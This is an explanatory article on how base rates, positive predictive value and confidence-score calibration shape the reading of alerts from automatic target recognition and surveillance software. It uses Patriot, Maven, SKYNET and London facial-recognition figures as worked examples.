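# Base rates and positive predictive value in reading target recognition confidence

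## What a detector reports and what the operator needs to know

Automatic target recognition software searches the output of a radar, camera or other sensor for objects of military interest and sorts them into types. Armed forces use it because their sensors collect far more than people can look at. The software usually attaches a number to each object it flags, between 0 and 1 or as a percentage, which its users loosely call the "confidence". When hostile vehicles are rare among everything the software has looked at, most of the vehicles it flags may be harmless, even if it is good by the usual engineering measures. In that case, "90%" beside a vehicle on a screen can greatly overstate the chance that the vehicle is hostile, though people easily read it as nine in ten.

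The same arithmetic causes problems in medical screening and air cargo inspection. Almost every quantity in the subject has several names because part of the vocabulary comes from medicine and part from radar engineering.

### From sensor data to an alert

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, describes a basic design with two components. A prescreener searches the whole image for whatever stands out from its surroundings, and a classifier then examines each of these objects more closely. Anything the sensor picks up and the software assesses is called a contact, including tanks but also farm trucks, hot patches of ground and gaps between trees. The software scores each contact by how strongly it resembles a target.

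Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold. A contact that scores above it triggers an alert, which a person sees as a box on an image, a symbol on a map or an entry in a report, typically with a location, a type such as "tank" and the score. Contacts that score below the threshold trigger no alert, and often nobody looks at them again.

A detector reports an object's type, but the operator also needs to know which side it belongs to. The chapter lists the T-72 tank among its awkward cases because both NATO members and their enemies use it, so a classifier can identify the tank correctly without establishing whose it is.

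Most of these systems keep a person between the alert and the weapon, an arrangement engineers call aided target recognition. That person's job varies. The Maven Smart System is the US Defense Department's main software platform for AI-assisted targeting. Its computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Analysts then check the labels. They could not search all the imagery themselves. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

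A drone operator has one screen and little time. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) describes onboard recognition software that lets Ukrainian drones lock on to a target about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km away in the best conditions, though people still decide whether to strike.

A Patriot battery is a ground-based missile unit whose radar and computers classify nearby aircraft and missiles, and its crew may have only seconds to act. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot software classified two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, the batteries fired, and three airmen died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days, a ratio it put at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.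 With 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very low rate of misclassification could kill friendly aircrew. The board also observed that the crews had been trained to trust the software, a habit that suits a heavy missile attack. In one of the two shootdowns, the operator accepted the software's advice to launch without first checking the available information himself, according to a naval research report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

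The rarity of hostile targets was only part of the problem. The board found that the radio system aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly had performed very poorly, and that batteries were often cut off from the wider air picture. But a better classifier could not have changed the proportion of hostile to friendly objects over Iraq in 2003.

### One table for all the rates

Suppose that target recognition software assesses 10,000 contacts, of which 50 are hostile. It raises an alert for 90% of the hostile contacts, which is 45, and mistakenly for 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. It raises no alert for the remaining 5 hostile contacts and 9,751 others.

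| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not hostile | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The operator receives 244 alerts, and 45 of them are real. That is 18%, or fewer than one in five.

Six rates can be calculated from this table. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a paper on measures for target detection, lists the synonyms given here for the first three.

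| Rate | Definition | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | share of hostile contacts that trigger an alert | 45 of 50 = 90% | sensitivity, recall, probability of detection |
| False-alarm rate | share of contacts that are not hostile but trigger an alert anyway | 199 of 9,950 = 2% | false positive rate, fall-out, probability of false alarm |
| Correct-rejection rate | share of contacts that are not hostile and trigger no alert | 9,751 of 9,950 = 98% | specificity, true negative rate |
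| Prevalence | share of all contacts that are hostile | 50 of 10,000 = 0.5% | base rate, prior probability |
| Positive predictive value | share of alerts that are real | 45 of 244 = 18% | precision |
| Negative predictive value | share of contacts without an alert that are in fact not hostile | 9,751 of 9,756 = 99.95% | |

The correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate, so a specification sheet that gives either has given both.

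The hit rate is the 45 hostile contacts that triggered an alert divided by all 50 hostile contacts, in the top row. The positive predictive value is the same 45 divided by all 244 alerts, in the first column, which include harmless contacts as well as hostile ones. The mixture depends on how many harmless contacts there were to begin with. Here there were 9,950, so a false alarm rate of only two per cent produced 199 false alerts, more than four times the number of real ones.

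*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper about screening populations for suspects, turns this into a rule of thumb based on comparing the expected numbers of false and true alerts. An alert loses much of its value as evidence once the two numbers are comparable, and nearly all of it when false alerts far outnumber true ones. In the example, the expected numbers are 199 false alerts and 45 true ones.

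The negative predictive value is high mainly because hostile contacts are rare. Of the contacts without an alert, 99.95% are harmless, but a broken system that never raised an alert would reach 99.5%, the harmless share of all contacts. The software lowers the hostile share among the contacts nobody will examine from one in 200 to about one in 1,950, which still leaves five hostile contacts among them.

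### The developer's question and the operator's

A developer wants to know what share of hostile contacts the software catches, while an operator looking at an alert wants to know what share of such alerts are hostile. The questions sound alike, but in the running example the answers are 90% and 18%, respectively.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), written for people who manage detection programmes in the US defence and homeland-security departments, labels the hit rate and false-alarm rate as the developer's perspective and the two predictive values as the operator's. In its invented example, a machine screens 10,100 items of air cargo for explosives, and 100 of them contain a threat. The machine catches 90 of the threats and raises 500 false alarms among the other 10,000 items, which gives a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Although the machine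 does well on the developer's measures, only 90 of its 590 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

Developers have a good reason to work with the hit rate and false-alarm rate. They can measure both on a test range, with a few dozen real vehicles and a set of decoys, without knowing how common such vehicles will be in the field. The predictive value from the same test depends on the mix they put on the range. If half of the 10,000 contacts in the running example were hostile, the same software would raise 4,500 true alerts and 100 false ones, and 98% of its alerts would be real. A predictive value from a balanced test set is therefore close to worthless as a forecast. Cazares advises managers to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate in the test, then use them with a realistic estimate of prevalence to calculate the predictive value.

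In *Diagnostic tests 2*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1994) wrote that a diagnostic test is meant to make a diagnosis, but that sensitivity and specificity do not give the probability that the diagnosis is correct. They added that when a disease is rare enough, many false positives are inevitable, however good the test.

The developer's numbers have another weakness. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of the contacts that correctly triggered no alarm. This is possible when the software receives a list of separate items, such as boxes on a conveyor belt. But when it searches a continuous stretch of road for buried bombs, Cazares questions how to count the times it correctly reported nothing. The count depends on whether someone divides the road into ten-metre or one-centimetre sections, and smaller sections produce a lower false-alarm rate.

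In the running example, if the developer had counted 995,000 harmless patches of ground instead of 9,950 harmless contacts, the same 199 false alerts would give a false-alarm rate of 0.02% instead of 2%. The operator would still receive 244 alerts, of which 45 were real. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate or a prevalence should therefore name the reference population, the set of contacts over which they counted it, and use the same set for both.

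Because of this difficulty, engineers often report false alarms per square kilometre, per hour or per image. Many also call that figure the "false alarm rate", and Cazares found defence documents that use the term interchangeably with the probability of false alarm and even with the predictive value. "False-alarm density" is a safer name, but the count can still be ambiguous. The textbook chapter points out that a single rock can produce 30 false alarms a second in video, and the tester has to decide whether to count them as one or thirty.

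Cazares says plainly that a low predictive value is not a reason to scrap a system. An analyst who examines only the 244 alerts in the running example will find 45 of the 50 hostile contacts with about a fortieth of the work of examining every contact. A predictive value of 18% is very useful if an alert leads to a closer look by an analyst or a second, better sensor, but disastrous if it leads directly to a missile launch.

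A low predictive value also means that false alerts take up operators' attention. In the early days of Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, more than half of detections were wrong, and special-operations troops who received the software disconnected it, according to Lawfare's account of a book on the project. Cazares recalls a worse case from 1987, when an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had switched off the audible alarm of the ship's warning system because its frequent beeps were annoying. These anecdotes don't isolate the effect of false alerts from other factors, but they do show that operators have to deal with the predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

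### Two ways to misread an alert

An operator working from the correct rates can still reach a wrong answer in two ways, and the difference between them matters for fixing the display.

The inverse error is mistaking the chance of an alert given a hostile contact for the chance of a hostile contact given an alert. For example, an operator who has heard that the software detects 90% of hostile vehicles sees an alert and concludes, without considering the false-alarm rate, that this vehicle is 90% likely to be hostile.

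Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand while giving too little weight to how common it is. An operator may know that the detector alerts on 90% of hostile contacts and 2% of harmless ones, and correctly conclude that an alert is strong evidence of a hostile contact. If hostile and harmless contacts were equally common, the chance that an alert came from a hostile contact would be 98%. But only one contact in 200 is hostile, so the chance is 18%. An operator who ignores the base rate and settles on 98% is further from the truth than one who mistakes the 90% detection rate for the chance that the contact is hostile.

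The score on the screen need not equal any of the rates in the table. *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks article by Daniel Eichler, a US military pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, begins with an imagined soldier whose tablet gives three approaching men a 59 percent chance of being hostile. They advise soldiers to learn to think in probabilities and to remember that such a group will turn out not to be hostile 41 times in 100. This advice is sound if 59 percent is the true probability where the soldier is standing, which Eichler and Thompson assume. The textbook chapter is more cautious, saying that a score of 0.8 for "tank" can count as a probability estimate under certain restrictions, and that such estimates often assume every class of target is equally common. Even a soldier who understood probability perfectly would misjudge the threat if the software had learned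 its percentages from a population in which half the groups were hostile and the local proportion was different.

Anyone who designs, sets up or judges such a display therefore first needs to calculate how many alerts will be real at a given prevalence. The next steps are to find out what the score measures, estimate how rare hostile contacts are and correct the score accordingly, and set the threshold, with a second check of whatever passes it. The remaining steps are to find out how operators read scores and alerts, decide what the display should show them, and test it before and during service. Experiments on whether showing the predictive value or the prevalence corrects the misreading bear on these last steps, but their results are mixed, so they need careful interpretation.

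## Calculating how many alerts are real

A full table of 10,000 contacts shows why only 45 of 244 alerts were real, but the fraction of alerts that are real depends only on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Plevris (2024), in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, applies it to software that searches photographs of bridges and buildings for damage, using the standard names for its parts. The prior probability is the chance that something is true before anyone sees the evidence. The likelihood is the chance of seeing that evidence if the thing is true, and the marginal probability is the chance of seeing it whether or not the thing is true. The posterior probability is the chance that the thing is true given the evidence.

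For a target alert, the prior is the prevalence, the likelihood is the hit rate, and the marginal probability is the share of all contacts that trigger an alert. The posterior is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × prevalence) ÷ (share of all contacts that trigger an alert)

Hostile and harmless contacts both trigger alerts, so the bottom of the fraction is a sum:

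share of all contacts that trigger an alert = (hit rate × prevalence) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

In the running example, hostile contacts that trigger an alert make up 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0045 of everything scanned, and harmless contacts that trigger one make up 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0199. Together they total 0.0244, so the share of alerts that are real is 0.0045 / 0.0244 = 0.184, the same 18% as before.

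### The odds form

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare two counts directly. Fifty hostile contacts against 9,950 harmless ones make odds of 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it measures how strongly an alert shifts those odds:

odds that an alert is real = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

This comes from writing Bayes' rule once for "hostile" and once for "not hostile", then dividing one by the other. The share of contacts that trigger an alert appears in both and cancels.

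The software in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. Multiplying odds of 1 to 199 by 45 gives 45 real alerts for every 199 false ones, or 45 out of 244. A rougher estimate, which needs no calculator, is the number of harmless contacts per hostile one divided by the likelihood ratio. Here that is 199 ÷ 45, or a little over four false alerts for each real one.

The odds form also separates the effect of the software from the effect of where it is used. A better classifier can raise the likelihood ratio, but only pointing the sensor somewhere with a larger share of hostile vehicles raises the odds before the alert.

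### Why high confidence does not rescue the result

Even if operators act only on high-confidence alerts, most of those alerts can still be false. Suppose the designer raises the threshold so that only the highest-scoring contacts trigger an alert. The hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, a quarter of what it was. Of the 50 hostile contacts, 30 now trigger an alert, and so do about 50 of the 9,950 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio has risen from 45 to 120, but only 38% of the alerts are real. The system also misses 20 hostile contacts instead of five.

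For nine out of ten alerts to be real, the odds that a contact is a target must be 9 to 1 after an alert. Starting from odds of 1 to 199, that takes a likelihood ratio of 9 × 199, or nearly 1,800. With a hit rate of 60%, the software could raise only about three false alarms in 9,950 harmless contacts.

Such a low rate is hard to measure. If a test produces no false alarms in a number of independent trials, a standard rule of thumb is that the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. A developer would therefore need to test about 10,000 harmless contacts without a false alarm before claiming a rate of three in 9,950, far more than the few dozen decoys that might be used on a test range.

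The table below gives the positive predictive value at a range of prevalences for three likelihood ratios. The running example has a ratio of 45, the stricter threshold has a ratio of 120, and a weak detector might have a ratio of 10, for example with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 9%.

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 45 | Likelihood ratio 120 | Likelihood ratio 1,800 |
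|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 38% | 90% |
| 1% | 9% | 31% | 55% | 95% |
| 5% | 34% | 70% | 86% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 83% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row shows what a developer sees on a balanced test set, where even the weak detector looks excellent. When targets are rare, a tenfold drop in prevalence lowers the predictive value about as much as a tenfold drop in the likelihood ratio. A designer who has measured the software's performance to within a few per cent but has guessed the prevalence to within a factor of ten therefore knows the predictive value only very roughly.

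### Searching an area instead of a list

These calculations assume a list of separate contacts, which a sensor sweeping open country does not produce. *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers* (Silk, 1995) analyses US Army tests in which people searched simulated and real infrared images for military vehicles. Silk had no count of correct rejections, so he used false alarms per image. For a sensor that covers ground, the equivalent is false alarms per square kilometre.

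The odds form still works. The number of real alerts is the hit rate times the number of hostile vehicles in the area, and the number of false ones is the false-alarm density times the area:

odds that an alert is real = (hit rate × hostile vehicles in the area) ÷ (false-alarm density × area)

This calculation assumes two false alarms per square kilometre, a density chosen to match the running example and not any particular sensor. If 50 hostile vehicles are hidden in 100 square kilometres and the software finds 90% of them, the operator gets 45 real alerts and 200 false ones, so about 18% of the alerts are real, as in the running example.

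Now suppose that a commander is unsure where the vehicles are and orders a search of 1,000 square kilometres. The vehicles have not moved, so there are still 45 real alerts, but there are now 2,000 false ones. Only 2% of alerts are real, although the software's specifications are the same. For 90% of alerts to be real over the larger area, the software could raise only five false alarms, or one per 200 square kilometres.

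Repeated sweeps have a similar effect. Ten passes over the original 100 square kilometres could also produce 2,000 false alarms, unless the system keeps a record of the rocks it has already flagged.

Silk also found that the false-alarm rate is not always fixed, at least when people do the detecting. In one series of tests, about 85% of the images contained exactly one vehicle. For part of the series, the experimenters used ten backgrounds and altered only the vehicle's pixels, in six different ways, to make it look less like a vehicle. The 36 observers missed more vehicles, but they also raised more false alarms, even though the backgrounds were unchanged. Silk's explanation was that they had learned to expect one target per image and were more likely to pick something else when they failed to find it.

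He concluded that observers' expectations affected their false alarms much more than scene clutter did. An analyst searching for vehicles may therefore have a different false-alarm rate after an attack warning than on a quiet day. Software with a fixed threshold isn't affected by expectations, but its false-alarm rate can still change with the terrain.

### Scoring 55 million people

The US National Security Agency's SKYNET program involved much rarer targets. Slides leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015 describe software that rated people in Pakistan by how closely their calls and movements resembled those of terrorist couriers. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, it used the phone records of about 55 million people. The slides gave a false-alarm rate of 0.008% in some tests and 0.18% in others. At those rates,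 screening all 55 million people would produce about 4,400 or 99,000 false alerts.

Calculating the predictive value also requires a hit rate and the number of real couriers. As an illustration, suppose there were 1,000 couriers and the software caught half of them. At the lower false-alarm rate, 500 of 4,900 alerts would be real, or about 10%. At the higher rate, 500 of 99,500 would be real, or 0.5%. The lower rate gives a likelihood ratio of 6,250, more than three times the ratio needed to reach 90% in the running example, but the predictive value is still low because the odds before the alert are about 1 to 55,000. Most alerts would be false even with several times as many couriers. At the same hit rate, half the alerts would be real only if Pakistan had 8,800 couriers at the lower false-alarm rate, or nearly 200,000 at the higher one.

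The false-alarm rates may be too optimistic. The agency trained the software on 100,000 randomly chosen people and seven known terrorists, then tested whether it could pick out one of those seven. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that testing the software on its training records would be a worthless measure of how well it works. If the 0.008% rate came from those 100,000 people, it is based on eight false alarms. With only seven known terrorists, each hit or miss changes the hit rate by about 14 percentage points.

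Ars Technica connected the program with US drone strikes in Pakistan and suggested that mislabelling might have killed innocent people, but the slides do not establish that. The last slide, from June 2012, describes the results as preliminary, with much left to do, and another shows the courier models as a small part of a larger set of analytical tools. None shows the output going to a strike list. Couriers are also useful to an intelligence agency mainly as people to follow.

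For that purpose, a list on which one name in ten is a courier would be very good, since only one person in 55,000 in the assumed population is a courier. Using the same list to choose people to kill would be appalling, because nine in ten of the people on it would not be couriers.

The highest-rated person was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to conflict areas to interview insurgents. He counts as a false alert if the software was meant to find terrorists, but arguably as a real one if it was meant to find people in close contact with them. Anyone calculating a predictive value therefore has to define a real alert before counting.

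### When most alerts are real although targets are rare

Most of a detector's alerts can still be correct when targets are rare, if its false-alarm rate is low enough. Police in London use live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers to a match. The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026 in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The entries add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts.

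Officers confirmed 17 of those alerts as false. They left another 49 as "true unconfirmed", and 13 have no classification. Between 97% and 99% of all the alerts were therefore real, depending on how many of the 62 unresolved ones were false. Yet the system raised a correct alert for only about one face in 1,700, so the people it was finding were about as rare as those in the top row of the table.

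The difference comes from the false-alarm rate, which was about one in 270,000 faces if only confirmed errors are counted. If the software caught half of the wanted people who walked past, its likelihood ratio was at least 29,000 and possibly above 130,000. The true hit rate is unknown because the record cannot include wanted people the cameras missed.

One likely reason for the performance is that the software compares each face with photographs of particular people, a much narrower task than judging whether a shape resembles a tank. Police can also stop the person to check whether an alert was right, which an analyst looking at a satellite image of a vehicle cannot do.

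The technology used to raise false alerts more often. In February 2020, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one real one, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false-alert rate was only 0.081%, but seven of the eight alerts were wrong. In four deployments at Oxford Circus in 2026, the cameras scanned about 152,000 faces and raised 38 alerts, of which officers confirmed 36 as correct and none as false. At the 2020 rate, they would have raised more than 120 false alerts.

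Big Brother Watch has long objected to police reporting errors as a share of all faces scanned, since that rate could be tiny even if every alert were wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives the total number of alerts as 2,077, so about 0.5% of alerts were false, which is also very low. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force pointed out that the sample was very small, and ten cases are too few to show whether the predictive value differs between groups.

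A trial by the British Transport Police, who police the railways, supports the objection. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police reported. If the rail cameras had raised correct alerts as often as the Metropolitan Police's cameras did in 2026, they would have raised about 200.

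The alert counts cannot show whether very few people on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed them. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) put the total in September at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Most public discussion of military target recognition gives a single "accuracy" figure, which is not enough to calculate a predictive value. Accuracy, in its usual technical sense, is the share of all contacts, hostile and harmless, that the software classifies correctly. In the running example, it correctly classifies 45 hostile and 9,751 harmless contacts out of 10,000, so its accuracy is 98%, even though 82% of its alerts are false. Software that never issued an alert would be 99.5% accurate, because only 50 of the contacts are hostile.

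Figures for the Maven Smart System show why it is hard to calculate how many alerts are real. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that, according to Pentagon data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Air Force Times still quoted those numbers in its 2026 coverage of the war with Iran, but did not give a false-alarm rate or say how common the objects were in the test.

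"60%" could mean several things, and they lead to very different answers for the 10,000 contacts in the running example:

- If it is the hit rate, 30 of the 50 hostile contacts trigger an alert. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, there are also 199 false alerts, and 13% of alerts are real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there are only about ten false alerts, and 75% are real.
- If it is the share of all contacts that the software classifies correctly, it makes 4,000 mistakes. Even if it catches every hostile contact, all 4,000 are false alarms, and about 1% of alerts are real.
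- If it is the share of alerts that are correct, it is already a predictive value, but only for the mixture of objects in the test.

A human analyst who identifies 84% of objects correctly is better than software that identifies 60% if both see the same objects and make false alarms equally often, but the published figures do not include the analysts' false-alarm rate either.

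## Finding out what the confidence score measures

The predictive value describes alerts as a group, but an operator also sees a confidence score beside each one. A contact marked "tank, 95%" looks more likely to be hostile than the average alert, but whether it is, and by how much, depends on how the software calculates the 95% and what the supplier checked it against. A designer needs to find out both before putting the number on a screen.

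### How the software calculates a score

Most recognition software now uses a neural network. The network's last stage produces a raw score for each type of object on a fixed list, such as tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier. Raw scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

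Suppose a contact has raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for personnel carrier. Softmax turns these into 94%, 5% and 2%, and the screen shows "tank, 94%". Now suppose a combine harvester drives past. It doesn't closely resemble anything on the list, so its raw scores are lower, at 1, −2 and −3. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, which are the same as before, so the screen again shows "tank, 94%". The percentage measures how well "tank" fits compared with "truck" and "personnel carrier", so it can be high even when the object is none of the three.

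Kae, Huang and Learned-Miller (2009), in *Bounding the Probability of Error for High Precision Recognition*, describe the same problem in software that reads printed text. If the software mistakes a stray mark for a character, it has to assign the mark to some letter, such as "t". They add that recognition software is often wrong even when the probability it calculates is extremely close to 1.

Object detectors have to find objects as well as name them. Some multiply the class score by an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. The drone detector in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses this product. Other detectors add "background" to the list of classes, or score each class separately so that every score can be low. These detectors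 can give a harvester a low score, but only if the training images taught the network to treat things like harvesters as background. Most detectors also delete overlapping boxes before reporting results, and *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that this kind of post-processing strongly affects how well the scores match the detector's actual accuracy.

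Some newer detectors search for whatever the user types in. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tests them on images of crops, warns that the same object may score 0.78 with one wording and 0.15 with another. A unit that changed its search phrase from "tank" to "armoured vehicle" could change every score on its screen without any change to the software.

The word "confidence" adds to the confusion because in statistics it describes how precisely someone has measured a value, as in "80% confidence that the true score lies between 0.7 and 0.9". *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls the word's use for a recognition score colloquial.

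### Vehicles that are not on the list

In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) measured how often software accepts unfamiliar objects as familiar ones. They trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft, then tested it on 50 others. Among images of unfamiliar aircraft that scored 0.9 or more, an ordinary score threshold accepted 87% as one of the familiar types.

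A newer image encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into numbers, did not help. With the older encoder, the figure was 48%. The newer one raised the share of familiar aircraft that the classifier accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also led to more high scores for aircraft the classifier had not been trained on.

Chen and colleagues propose checking whether a contact resembles the training examples of the type it was matched with. This check cut the share of high-scoring unfamiliar aircraft that the software accepted from 87% to 7%, but raised the share of familiar aircraft it rejected from 48% to 70%. When they instead tightened the ordinary threshold until the software rejected the same share of familiar aircraft, it still accepted 33% of the high-scoring unfamiliar ones. The check is therefore worth having, but it makes the software miss many real targets.

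A designer should ask the supplier for the list of target types, the civilian vehicles that the training images included as non-targets, and how the system handles a vehicle in neither group. The designer should also ask how the supplier marked the test. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers have to decide whether detecting the civilian version of a military truck counts as correct. If the supplier counted it, the score may be based partly on detections of civilian pickups.

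### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the proportion of contacts that are identified correctly. For example, about 80% of all contacts that score 0.8 should be identified correctly. To check this, a tester sorts detections into bins by score and counts the correct ones in each bin. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 detections.

| Scores | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
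|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high, which engineers call overconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

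ECE = (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.09

The average error is nine percentage points, but the gap is 15 points for the highest scores, which are the most likely to lead to a strike. ECE also ignores direction, so scores that are 15 points too low raise it as much as scores that are 15 points too high. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proposes a separate measure of overconfidence that stayed low in simulations when scores were accurate or too low.

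A supplier can also get a low ECE by counting the many low-scoring boxes that detectors typically produce and operators never see. Suppose the tester adds 9,000 of these boxes to the example, with an average score of 0.02, and 1% are correct. The gap between their average score and their precision is only 0.01, so the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.018, although nothing has changed for the operator. The supplier should therefore calculate ECE only on detections above the threshold in use, and provide the whole table of bins.

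The result also depends on what counts as correct. Testers usually require an overlap of at least 0.5 between the detector's box and the true one, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this rule works badly for people in infrared images taken from drones. If a person fills a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a detection that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of 0.30 and counts as wrong. With a box eight times as large in each direction, the same error gives 0.87. Of the detections that failed the overlap rule and had no other person nearby, 84% passed a rule based mainly on distance, and a commander would probably call most of those correct.

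A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless. If software gave all 10,000 contacts in the running example a score of 0.005, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 0.5% of the contacts are hostile, but they would not help distinguish hostile contacts from the others.

Calibration also doesn't cover the places where the software drew no box, so a calibrated 95% beside one vehicle is no evidence that the road behind it is clear. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested whether detectors' scores could be used to estimate the chance that a region is empty, and got an ECE of 0.99, close to the worst possible. A standard correction lowered it to 0.54. Another lowered it to 0.002, but only for regions of the size used to fit it.

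### Repairing the scores

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before softmax. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images the network did not train on. With a temperature of 2, the tank's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence falls from 94% to 74%. "Tank" still has the highest score, because dividing by the same number keeps the types in the same order. The harvester's confidence also falls to 74%, so temperature scaling does not help distinguish it from the tank.

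Temperature scaling became popular after Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident. *Socrates Loss* (2026) cites more recent evidence that, depending on their design, some networks are underconfident, while others are overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence scores with a single number, which cannot correct every kind of calibration error. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an infrared person detector the measured temperature difference between each person and the surroundings. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 for versions in which they had scrambled the link between person and background or removed the absolute temperature scale. Temperature scaling removed most of the error that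 came from the absolute scale, but the error from the link with the background remained.

### When conditions change

Scores that match outcomes on the supplier's images may not match them in fog or at night. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on road scenes from clear days only, then tested them in other conditions (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). Three belong to the fast YOLO family, which is popular on small devices. The table shows their ECE.

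| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three YOLO models | 0.016–0.021 | 0.013–0.019 | 0.014–0.016 | 0.015–0.017 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Calibration and detection can fail separately. The YOLO models, whose results look very good, lost more than half of their detection performance at night on a standard measure that combines hits and false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another case, where recalibration improved a detector's scores on foggy street scenes but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

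The night images also contained 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. The newest YOLO model's performance fell by 22% for cars and 91% for trucks, but there were so few trucks that their drop barely affects an average over all detections. Missile launchers among ordinary lorries would be similarly outnumbered, so the supplier should report calibration separately for each type of target that matters.

Other recent results are less reassuring about the scores. Suttorp and colleagues' drone detector, which combines ordinary and thermal cameras, had an ECE of 0.003 when the drone's temperature differed slightly from its background's, 0.053 in moderately difficult cases and 0.178 in the hardest. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports that models that label satellite images tended to be overconfident under cloud. The review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) concludes that calibration often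 fails in new conditions, that scores can become too high or too low, and that the error can vary with an object's type, size and position in the image.

Recalibrating the scores for a new setting usually takes labelled images from that setting, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. A unit that has just moved its drones to a new valley has none, so the commander needs to know which sensor, height, viewing angle, season and weather the calibration images came from, and whether any were synthetic.

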